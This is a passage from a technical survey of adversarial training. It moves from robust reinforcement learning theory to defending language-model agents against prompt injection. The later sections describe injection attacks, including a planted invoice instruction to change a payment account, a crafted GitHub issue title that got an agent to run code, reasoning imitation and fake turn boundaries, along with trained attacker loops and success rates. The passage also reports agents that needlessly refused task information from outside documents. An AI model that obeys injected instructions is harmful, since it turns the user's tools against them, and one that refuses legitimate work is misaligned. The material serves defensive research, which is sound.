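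Hidden information weakens the second theorem in the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the permitted shortfall grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+g$. Here $g$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest average regret that any policy could have in deployment. If the adversary can choose T-shaped mazes but deployment contains only ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, $g$ is $1-0=1$. No agent could lose more than 0.9 in those mazes, so the bound is useless. (Choosing levels by regret can also distort how often hidden events occur in training, the subject of *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022).)

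Beukman and colleagues built their experiments to produce stagnation and acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, in many of which one policy could do well on every level. Inaccurate regret estimates may also have helped prevent stagnation by steering adversaries away from levels with high but unavoidable regret. If so, better estimates would correct the failure in the keys-and-chests task but make stagnation more likely wherever agents cannot see everything they need.

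## When adversarial training cases and deployment cases do not match

An agent that cannot observe a condition must act on its probability, which it learns from training episodes. An adversary changes that probability when it picks the condition more or less often than it occurs in deployment. Suppose a car gets a reward of 10 for driving fast on a dry road and −20 for driving fast on ice that it cannot see, while driving slowly gets 6 on either surface. If 5% of deployment episodes have ice, driving fast gets an average of $0.95\times10-0.05\times20=8.5$, which is better than driving slowly. But if the adversary's curriculum (its changing selection of training levels) puts ice in half the episodes, driving fast averages −5 in training, and the agent learns to drive slowly. In deployment, it then gets 2.5 less reward per episode, on average, than it would by driving fast.

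A much milder distortion has the same effect. Driving fast earns $10-30q$ when a share $q$ of episodes have ice, and this falls below 6 once $q$ exceeds about 13%. Better training doesn't help, because the objective is partly at fault. Compared with a driver who knows where the ice is, driving fast has a regret of 26 on ice, and driving slowly has a regret of 4 on a dry road. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret drives fast in only 13% of episodes, chosen at random. In deployment, it earns about 6.3 per episode, 2.2 less than a car that always drives fast.

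If the car could see the ice, it would drive slowly on ice and fast elsewhere, however often the curriculum chose each surface. Partial evidence is not enough. Let $\tau$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{ice}\mid\tau)}{P(\text{dry}\mid\tau)}=\frac{P(\text{ice})}{P(\text{dry})}\cdot\frac{P(\tau\mid\text{ice})}{P(\tau\mid\text{dry})}.$$

The curriculum changes how often a condition occurs in training, but not how reliably the agent's observations indicate it. Suppose a frost warning lights up on 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. When the light is off, the true chance of ice in deployment is 1.2%, so the car should drive fast. An agent trained with ice in half its episodes acts as if the chance were 18% and drives slowly.

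### Teaching the agent the true odds

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* proposes two corrections. The simpler one lets the curriculum choose everything except the hidden condition, which the program draws at its true frequency. The researchers tried this in a game where the agent walks through up to eight rooms, kicks down the locked doors between them, then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is the right choice in 70% of levels and earns a reward of 3, while the banana is right in the other 30% and earns 10. Always eating the banana earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

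When the curriculum could choose the right fruit as well as the rooms, it kept switching between the two fruits to keep regret high, and its agents had the lowest returns of any method. Domain randomisation kept the odds of each fruit being right correct, but its agents struggled to get through the rooms, and their average return levelled off at about 1.0. When the odds were fixed and the curriculum chose only the rooms, agents learned to eat the banana and solved levels with more rooms. Distorting the odds did less damage when the true odds were far from the point where both fruits are equally good, because the curriculum then had to shift them further to change the best choice. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, a 2026 paper, notes that reinforcement learning is already unstable because the agent's changing behaviour alters its training data, and that such shifts add to this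 instability.

Fixing the odds has a cost when the hidden condition affects the whole episode. A car that meets ice only at its true frequency gets little practice on it. The second correction, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum seek out icy tracks but changes what the agent learns from them:

1. The agent drives on a track that the curriculum has chosen.
2. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state. It then redraws the ice on every stretch of track the car has not yet visited, using the true odds given the ice met so far.
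3. The second simulator carries out the agent's action, and the agent learns from the reward and next state that result.

In the experiment, the ice rate varied from track to track and averaged about 6%. If 10 of the first 20 stretches of a track were icy, the second simulator would put ice on each remaining stretch with a probability of about 31%. The agent thus practices on ice and still learns how often to expect it.

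If training reaches equilibrium, SAMPLR's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the situations that arise on every level, including rare ones, when what happens next follows the true odds. The proof requires a simulator that can restart from any state, knowledge of the true odds, and training levels that cover everything that can occur in deployment.

The researchers tested the method on simulated Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table shows average returns over ten training runs.

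| Share of track with ice | Domain randomisation | Regret curriculum | Curriculum with fixed odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Under the true distribution, only about one track in 2,000 has ice on more than 40% of its length, so the last three rows are good evidence that SAMPLR helps with rare conditions. It did not reduce performance on ordinary tracks. However, the second simulator modeled the car and the ice perfectly, and a learned model would introduce errors.

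Agents trained with the uncorrected curriculum saw too little ice, the opposite of the problem with the car in the worked example. The researchers think this happened because dry tracks allow higher returns and so produced higher regret estimates. An adversary therefore does not necessarily make an agent too cautious, because the direction of the error depends on how the program scores levels.

### States that training never reaches

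SAMPLR cannot correct the odds of a condition that never occurs in training. Research on robust decision processes examines this opposite mismatch. A robust decision process starts from the transition probabilities of the training environment, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Around them it places a set of alternatives, such as all those within a chosen distance. A planner works backwards from the last step and assumes the worst alternative each time:

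$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim\tilde P}\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

Here $V_h(s)$ is the best worst-case return from state $s$ at step $h$, and $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of alternatives for action $a$ in that state. The planner calculates the adversary's choice as a minimum, so the adversary cannot get stuck as a learned one can. Planning still requires knowledge of the training environment, which an agent can gain only by visiting its states.

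Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that this can make the problem unsolvable. Their example has a good state, which earns 1 per step, and a bad state, which earns nothing. Every episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state, and in training the agent always stays there. The environment has two versions, which differ in which of two actions in the bad state is more likely to lead back to the good state. The alternatives to the training environment include any transition probabilities within a total-variation distance of $\rho$ from the training ones, so they can move up to a share $\rho$ of the probability to other states.

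Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1, the better action leads back with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. In the worst case, the agent slips into the bad state 10% of the time, and every chance of getting back is 10 percentage points lower. An agent that knows the better action has a worst-case return of

$$1+0.9\times1.9+0.1\times0.8=2.79,$$

and one that takes the other action gets 2.71. Training data look identical in both versions, because the agent never enters the bad state. Whatever the agent decides to do there, it loses at least 0.04 per episode on average in one of the two versions, and a million more episodes would not reduce the loss. The theorem extends this to longer episodes. Total regret, here the shortfall in worst-case return added up over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, grows in proportion to $\rho HK$.

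A learner that could place itself in the bad state and try both actions would solve the problem quickly. The problem is impossible because the learner can only visit states that ordinary training episodes reach. Making the bad state barely reachable hardly helps. If the agent enters it with probability $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the episode length, training and deployment have the same support, but with 50-step episodes a learner would need about $10^{15}$ episodes to expect one visit.

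### An assumption that makes learning possible

Lu and colleagues restore efficient learning by assuming that the worst state has a worst-case return of zero. The simplest example is a fail state, such as a robot lying on its back, unable to get up. Once there, the agent earns nothing whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn about the state. Shifting probability towards such a state is then always the most harmful change.

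Under this assumption, the worst case over the total-variation set can be rewritten as

$$\min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[V]=(1-\rho)\min_{\tilde P\in\mathcal B(s,a)}\mathbb E_{\tilde P}[V],$$

where $\mathcal B(s,a)$ contains only distributions that make no next state more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as in training. Suppose the next state is worth 1 or 3 with equal probability, and $\rho$ is 0.1. Moving a tenth of the probability from the better state to a fail state gives $0.5\times1+0.4\times3=1.7$. On the right-hand side, the worst permitted reweighting gives the states probabilities of 0.556 and 0.444, with an average value of 1.889, and nine-tenths of that is also 1.7. The right-hand side uses only states that occur in training. States can become more likely by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$ at every step, but the factor $1-\rho$ shrinks their importance at the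 same rate.

The assumption doesn't teach the agent how to behave in unfamiliar states. If the two-state example also has a fail state, the agent goes there in the worst case instead of to the bad state. The best worst-case return drops from 2.79 to 2.71, and the agent achieves 2.71 even if it always takes the wrong action in the bad state. It may therefore still choose wrongly if it reaches the bad state in deployment. The guarantee holds in that case only because it already allowed for the fail state, which is worse.

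With the assumption, the number of episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return is roughly proportional to

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\cdot\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. A larger set of alternatives makes learning faster. If the worst case ends the useful part of an episode with probability 0.1 at each step, that part lasts about ten steps on average, so later steps matter little. This also means that a $\rho$ of 0.1 is a severe assumption for long tasks, since over 50 steps the agent would almost certainly fail at some point.

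A July 2026 revision by Lu and colleagues applies the method to an agent that learns how much a warehouse should order under one pattern of demand and then faces another. An emergency state, entered when the backlog of unfilled orders grows too large, serves as the fail state. The revision also adds an opponent that adapts between episodes. The environment remains a separate adversary because its worst case can depend on the agent's action, while the opponent must move without seeing that action.

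### How much coverage learning requires

Many tasks have no fail state, so later work looked for weaker conditions. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, compare how often a policy visits each state in training and in the worst case. Their supremal visitation ratio is

$$C_{vr}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q^{\pi}_h(s)}{d^{\pi}_h(s)},$$

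where $d^{\pi}_h(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in training, and $q^{\pi}_h(s)$ is the same probability in the worst case. It resembles the ratio $W$ in the change-of-distribution bound, but applies to states along the way, which depend on the agent's own actions.

ORBIT's regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$, apart from other factors, and provably no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general. If the worst case makes some state 100 times as common, reaching a given accuracy takes about 100 times as many episodes. In a small test environment, the learned policy moved further from the best one as $C_{vr}$ rose. On Frozen Lake, a standard task in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, ORBIT outperformed a non-robust learner in most of the altered versions.

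Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, aim to remove this dependence. They state regret bounds that need neither fail states nor a limit on $C_{vr}$, for sets based on two other distances between a new distribution $Q$ and the training distribution $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_s Q(s)\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)},\qquad D_{\chi^2}=\sum_s\frac{(Q(s)-P(s))^2}{P(s)}$$

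Their method needed fewer episodes than ORBIT on Frozen Lake and a gambling problem. Although they argue that rarely visited states cause no difficulty with these distances, their bound for the Kullback–Leibler distance $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows as the smallest transition probability in training shrinks. The bound also contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which exceeds $10^{86}$ for episodes of only $H = 10$ steps.

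Their chi-squared bound grows only polynomially with episode length, which conflicts with a simple example. An agent starts at the top of a staircase. At each step in training, it either goes down one stair or leaves for a safe state that earns 1 per step, each with probability one half. At the bottom, one of two actions leads to the safe state and the other to a dead end. A chi-squared radius of 1 allows the chance of going down to rise from one half to 1, because $(1-0.5)^2/0.5+(0-0.5)^2/0.5=1$, so in the worst case every episode reaches the bottom. With 100 stairs, the agent gets there in training only about once in $10^{30}$ episodes, so a learner can only guess which action is right. No polynomial bound can hold as the staircase gets longer. He and colleagues' ratio is $2^{100}$ here, which correctly reflects that the problem is hopeless. Some assumption about coverage therefore seems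 unavoidable, even when training and deployment have the same support.

Work in 2026 has extended the problem to several players. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) treats exploration as a separate task in which the learner plans how to reach rarely visited combinations of states and actions under pessimistic assumptions about the environment. To make this possible, one program controls all the players during exploration. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) also treats learning from actual play as potentially much harder than learning from a simulator that can start in any state.

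### What each distance covers

The choice of distance determines which new cases a guarantee covers. The Kullback–Leibler distance is infinite if any case that never occurs in training has positive probability in deployment. A Kullback–Leibler ball, the set of all distributions within some finite distance of the training distribution, therefore contains only distributions that reweight the training cases, however large its radius. The same is true of a chi-squared ball. A total-variation ball of radius $\rho$ also contains distributions in which new cases, of any kind, have a total probability of up to $\rho$.

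The table shows how common an event can become within each ball when the radius is 0.1. (The three scales measure different things, so equal radii are not equally demanding.)

| Probability in training | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| One in a million | 10% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Zero | 10% | 0 | 0 |

If the event is the agent's failure, each entry is the highest failure rate the guarantee allows. An agent that never fails on any training case has a guaranteed failure rate of zero in every Kullback–Leibler ball, but only because the ball excludes all new cases. Whether a total-variation ball includes new cases depends on how the distance is defined. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier papers usually defined it in a way that excludes unseen states, so two total-variation guarantees with the same radius can cover different conditions.

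None of these distances takes account of how similar two conditions are. To a total-variation ball, a load of 10.1 kilograms is as new as one of 500. The Wasserstein distance measures similarity through the cost of turning one distribution into the other:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big]$$

Here $c(z,z')$ is the cost of changing case $z$ into case $z'$, and $M$ ranges over all ways of matching the cases in $P$ with those in $Q$. Suppose a robot trains with loads of 5 and 10 kilograms, each half the time, and the cost is the squared difference in kilograms.

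| Change in deployment | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg in 90% of episodes, 5 kg in 10% | 0.37 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Every 10 kg load becomes 11 kg | Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 kg replaces 10 kg in 1% of episodes | Infinite | 0.01 | 4 |

A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 includes the slightly heavier loads but neither of the other changes. It still allows 30-kilogram loads in 0.125% of episodes. A designer who expects the same loads in different proportions needs one of the other distances.

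Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turn the Wasserstein ball into a training method for supervised learning. Their adversary has no fixed limit on how far it can change a training example, but it pays a price $\gamma$ for each unit of cost. For an example $z_0$, it looks for

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big],$$

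and the network trains on the altered example that achieves this value. By definition, $\ell(z)\le\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$ for every pair of examples. Averaging over the cheapest matching between $P$ and $Q$ gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho$$

for every distribution $Q$ within a Wasserstein distance of $\rho$. If $\gamma$ is 2, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the average of $\phi_\gamma$ is 0.05, the expected loss in deployment is at most 0.07. (A certificate computed from a finite sample also needs an allowance for sampling error.)

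The bound is valid only if the search finds the true maximum. Ordinary adversarial training can't guarantee this, but Sinha and colleagues can when the loss changes smoothly with the input and $\gamma$ is large enough. The subtracted penalty for altering the input then curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the search has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small ball, so they guarantee only small to moderate robustness. Finding the worst alteration is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner, and they recommend smooth units instead.

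The guarantee also depends on whether the cost function reflects the changes the agent will encounter in deployment. Under a cost function based on pixel values, for instance, the one-pixel shifts in Korkmaz's Atari tests can count as large changes.

### Certifying only some predictions

A learner can make guarantees case by case instead of limiting how different deployment may be, and give none where its data are insufficient. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that do this. The designer chooses a class of possible rules and assumes the true rule is among them. After training, the learner keeps every rule that fits all the data. It certifies a prediction if all the remaining rules agree on it, and otherwise abstains.

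For example, assume that a robot can carry every load up to some unknown weight and none above it. In training it carried 5 and 10 kilograms and dropped 20. The limit must lie between 10 and 20 kilograms, so the learner can certify success at 7 kilograms and failure at 40, even though it never saw either load. It abstains at 15. These certificates hold for any deployment distribution, including one that shares no cases with training, but they depend on the assumption of a single weight limit. If the gripper also drops very light objects, the learner may wrongly certify success on one of them.

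When an attacker may have altered the input, the learner also reports a radius within which its prediction stays correct. If the robot's scale reads 7 kilograms, the prediction of success is correct as long as the reading is off by less than 3 kilograms. This guarantee is stronger than the Atari certificates, which covered only whether the action would change. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with the same guarantee and assumption can certify a larger radius at any point.

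How much the learner certifies depends on the class of rules. Balcan and colleagues show that for rules that separate two categories with a straight boundary, the certified region can cover most of a new distribution when both distributions are suitably well behaved. A class broad enough to describe a large neural network would usually contain rules that fit the training data but disagree almost everywhere else, so the learner would nearly always abstain. In Johansson and colleagues' square, two such rules would be enough to make the learner abstain throughout the quadrants without training data.

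These results concern classification. An agent that abstains must still act, and stopping or asking for help is useful only where doing so is safe. In Lu and colleagues' bad state, a reliable learner would correctly report that it doesn't know which action leads back, but it would still have to choose one.

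## Language-model agents trained to resist injected instructions

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a user's request, calls tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system, reads what the tools return and decides what to do next. These agents have to keep working with text they cannot trust. If an agent that handles email stopped whenever a message looked suspicious, anyone able to send it a message could stop it from working.

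In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user might ask for a summary of this month's invoices, one of which tells the reader to change the account that receives the rent. A human assistant would know that this instruction came from a supplier, not the employer. The model receives the request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, and has learned only imperfectly to tell them apart. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a coding agent ran an attacker's code after reading a title the attacker had crafted for a GitHub issue (a public report of a software fault).

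The adversary's set contains every text an outsider could put where the agent will read it. The adversary can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model itself. Wording has no equivalent of the pixel limits that made certificates possible for Atari agents, and two texts with the same effect may share no words. Researchers therefore rely on measured attack success rates, the share of attacked episodes in which the agent does what the adversary wanted. They also measure how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero.

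### How attacker and defender train together

The largest published example of adversarial training for such agents comes from OpenAI. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a language model to write injections while several other models learned to resist them. Each round of training runs as follows:

1. A program picks a task, a defending model, a place where the attacker may write and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a simulated secret key to an outside server.
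2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject submissions that break the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The program inserts the injection into the task, and the defender continues from that point.
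5. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attacker wanted. The defender earns a reward for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded behaviour of both models more likely.

The game is not zero-sum, because a defender that overreacts and abandons its task loses its reward without giving the attacker one. The attacker can usually change only one tool response or a few unprotected files per episode.

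Training an attacker against several defenders serves the same purpose as training a robot controller against a population of adversaries. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. The full version used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. It found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from a public competition that it had not trained on, it succeeded more often than human attackers. One of its injections imitated the victim's reasoning, and the victim treated the planted conclusion as its own.

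### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Tests of defences often use a fixed list of injections written in advance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared such tests with adaptive attacks, which rewrite an injection after seeing how the defended agent responds. The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. When the agent was protected by PIGuard, a filter that tries to detect injections before the agent reads them, 3.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 33.8% of the adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks' success rate was slightly higher than the 32.1% they achieved without any defence.

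Averaged across the defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of cases. He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable on them. PIGuard still clearly failed, since it gave no protection on those 40 cases.

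An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, which matters as much as the attack method. An injection that works once in 1,000 attempts looks harmless in a single test, but an attacker who can make 800 independent attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains the model on simple simulated injections, had an average attack success rate of 12.5% in adaptive tests by He and colleagues. Chen and colleagues measured 78.8% when they allowed 800 attempts per task with one of the most powerful known attacks. The two tests also used different tasks and attack methods, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole difference.

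Even an adaptive attacker may overlook a technique that works, so a failed search doesn't prove safety here either. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind, whose model Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. The model held out in only 36% of scenarios when the attacker had to use text that imitates the boundary between one speaker's turn and the next. The general attacker could also use that technique, so its lower success rate shows that its search was incomplete.

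### An attacker that repeats a few tricks

An obvious improvement on training with fixed attacks is to add attacks from a learning adversary. He et al. tried this with RL-Hammer, an existing method that trains a language model to write injections. The attacker received a reward of 1 when the victim completed both the attacker's task and the user's, and 0 otherwise. The researchers rewrote the successful hijackings as demonstrations of correct behaviour, added them to demonstrations based on fixed attacks, and trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them all.

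The attack success rate on one family of injections held out of training rose from 25.7% before training to 30.7% afterwards, but the average over all five held-out families fell, as the table shows. The last column gives the results of a genetic search, an adaptive attack that keeps the most successful injections and produces variations on them.

| Model | Clean tasks completed | Unseen fixed attacks that succeeded | Tasks hijacked by genetic search |
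|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 33.3% | 23 of 40 |
| After training | 49.5% | 19.6% | 16 of 40 |

Training therefore made the agent safer on average but considerably worse at its ordinary work. The increase of five percentage points on one family is small enough that another sample of tasks might not reproduce it. The improvement in the average is also weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because RL-Hammer's attacks had converged on two templates, and both are among the five families that He and colleagues used as unseen attacks. Some of the improvement probably came from attacks the agent had, in effect, trained on.

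According to He and colleagues, the attacker comes to use less varied techniques because its reward depends only on success. Suppose an attacker uses technique A half the time and technique B half the time, and A succeeds in 60% of attempts and B in 50%. The average success rate is 55%. The learning algorithm compares each attempt with that average, so it makes A steadily more common and B rarer, even though B would still hijack the victim half the time. The defender then trains on thousands of versions of A and hardly sees B, so even a very low training loss guarantees little against an attacker who uses only B.

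*AutoPI* shows that the attacker that succeeds most often does not always find the most varied attacks. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into 34 techniques according to how an attacker constructs them. They ran two versions of their own attacker against a larger Qwen model, with 529 attempts per task. The version that kept refining a strong existing injection broke 67.0% of the scenarios, using 20 techniques. The version that worked through the whole catalogue of techniques broke 42.9%, but succeeded with 31 techniques. A developer who chose between them by success rate would therefore collect less varied training data. They did not train a defender on either collection, so they haven't shown that the more varied one would produce a safer agent.

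### A larger collection that trained a weaker agent

A November 2026 study of a system called PIPETTE compared defenders trained on different collections of attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that two learned attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks not used to train either copy. The last row gives each copy's worst result.

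| | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks the attacker broke | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The attacker with the higher success rate produced the more vulnerable agent. But the test used only 40 tasks, and a difference this large would appear in roughly one test in ten even if the two agents were equally vulnerable. The same pattern held in three of the four setups tested. This adds only a little evidence, because at least three of four would match almost a third of the time if each setup were equally likely to favor either agent. Simple attacks had also already worked on the unprotected model in all 40 tasks, so the rates don't estimate how often an ordinary task would go wrong. The results do show that a larger collection of successful attacks cannot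 be assumed to produce a safer agent.

The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, it reuses that trick on task after task. But by their measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training, so repetition alone doesn't explain why one was worse. The particular tricks in each may have mattered more. The study comes from the same three universities as the June paper and appears to use the same model and test tasks, so it is not independent confirmation.

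### Rewarding new techniques

Before agents became common, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier automated attackers were usually either varied or effective, but rarely both. Rewarding variety requires measuring it, and an attacker can easily satisfy simple measures without finding anything new. *PISmith* (2026) describes how ordinary reinforcement learning makes an attacker's choices so predictable that it stops exploring. It counters this by encouraging randomness in what the attacker writes, though random wording can still express the same trick. RL-Hammer also checks for variety, but according to Zorz, its designers found that the attacker passed the check by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

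He and colleagues compare the techniques instead of the words:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and writes a short description of its technique, for example that it presents the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's own task list.
2. A second model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A program looks for a small dictionary of basic techniques that can be combined to approximate all the vectors.
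4. When the attacker writes a new injection, the program selects the basic techniques that fit it best. A language model then judges how completely they explain it, on a scale from 1 to 5.
5. After every 50 training steps, the program adds successful injections that scored 1 or 2 to the archive and rebuilds the dictionary.

Step 3 solves

$$\min_{V,A}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-VA\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert A\rVert_1,$$

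where the columns of $X$ are the description vectors, the columns of $V$ are the basic techniques and $A$ holds the weights that combine them. The last term penalises large weights, so each description uses only a few basic techniques. If $e$ is the score from step 4, the attacker's diversity reward is

$$r_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{e-1}{4}.$$

An injection that the dictionary fully explains gets no diversity reward, and one that it cannot explain at all gets the maximum of 1. In the example with techniques A and B, suppose the dictionary fully explains A but not B, and the diversity reward counts for a fifth as much as success. B is then worth $0.5+0.2=0.7$ on average and A only 0.6, so the attacker switches to B. Once B is in the dictionary, its bonus disappears and the attacker has a reason to look for a third technique. (The real algorithm rescales the two rewards before combining them, but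 the incentive is the same.)

To test this reward separately, He and colleagues divided the attacker's training into phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. With the diversity reward, the success rate of a held-out attack against these defenders fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The opposite trends fit the diagnosis, but the rate with the diversity reward started 30 percentage points higher than the rate without it and ended only five points lower.

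### Checking actions against the user's request

In the second part of the remedy, He and colleagues train the agent to reason before each action about whether the latest text is an attempt to divert it from the user's task, and whether its planned tool calls would make sense given only the user's request. They chose these questions because the attacker can't rewrite the user's request, but can rewrite the text that a filter or trained model checks for signs of an injection.

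Their complete method, RETA, first trains an attacker against a frozen, undefended copy of the model and saves every successful injection. It then trains the defender on those injections, with separate rewards for refusing the attacker's task, completing the user's task and answering the two questions properly. The attacker never trains against the improved defender, so the adversarial loop runs only once. The next table shows how the parts contributed on Qwen3-4B.

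| Training | Clean tasks completed | Unseen fixed attacks that succeeded | Tasks hijacked by genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks only | 44.3% | 26.0% | 20 of 40 |
| Varied learned attacks | 55.7% | 4.2% | 7 of 40 |
| Varied learned attacks, with reasoning and separate rewards | 60.8% | 2.9% | 3 of 40 |

When there were no injected instructions, the RETA agent completed almost as many tasks as the untrained model, which completed 61.9%. Six adaptive attacks against the agent succeeded 2.9% of the time on average, and genetic search was the most effective. Three hijackings in 40 tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The agent was trained on tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life but tested on tasks from AgentDojo, so it had learned something that carried over to new kinds of work.

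The reasoning check did not prevent every failure. In several of the hijacked episodes, the agent stated that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out. Neither the reasoning reward nor the outcome reward tests whether each action follows from the reasoning before it. In other episodes, the agent refused to use information that the user's task required, only because it came from an outside document.

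PIPETTE also combines a reward for new techniques with a check on each action. Zorz reports that fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against two small models trained this way. Attackers that revised their injections about 250 times hijacked up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks across three models. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of tasks without injections, slightly more than before this training, so the protection didn't come from refusing tasks.

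### How far resistance transfers

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on three kinds of injection and evaluating it on three others. They used a language model to build simulated software systems, such as hospital databases and booking services, and to find places in them where an outsider could leave text. The reward was the agent's score on the user's task minus its score on the attacker's.

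| Training | Success rate of the three test attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 37.19% |
| Ordinary tasks without attacks | 28.75% |
| Three other kinds of attack | 26.92% |
| All six kinds | 25.45% |

Training on three kinds of attack gave most of the benefit of training on all six, mostly because training without any attacks had already lowered the attacks' success rate by 8.4 percentage points. Training on the three kinds lowered it by another 1.8 points, and adding the test attacks to training lowered it by a further 1.5. The experiment mainly shows that an agent that is better at its job is harder to distract. It is weak evidence that resistance learned from one kind of injection carries over to another.

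Including attacks in training made more difference in another comparison by Mou and colleagues, which tested the models in a different environment, AgentDojo, built by other researchers. Ordinary training lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 29.2% to 27.1%, while training with attacks lowered it to 18.3%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rate was 14.2% before training, 13.1% after ordinary training and 7.2% after training with attacks. Resistance thus carried over to unfamiliar tools and tasks. All these tests used fixed attacks, so they provide little evidence about resistance to an attacker who can revise the attack.

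In October 2026, Chen and colleagues trained a defender against one adaptive attack and tested it against three others. For each training example, a language model tried up to 240 times to find an injection that worked, and the defender trained on the strongest one. This is adversarial training, but the defender learns from pairs of good and bad responses instead of rewards. The most successful of the three test attacks broke 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 94.0% when Meta-SecAlign was the defender. In the AgentDojo test, with 800 attempts per task, the rate was 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The defended model did about as well as the original model on nine tests of ordinary ability.

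Part of the improvement came from correcting the training objective. Let $y_w$ be a response that follows the user's request and $y_l$ one that follows the injection. The trained model is $\pi$, the undefended model is $\pi_0$, and $x'$ is the input with the injection and $x$ the same input without it. The SecPO loss is

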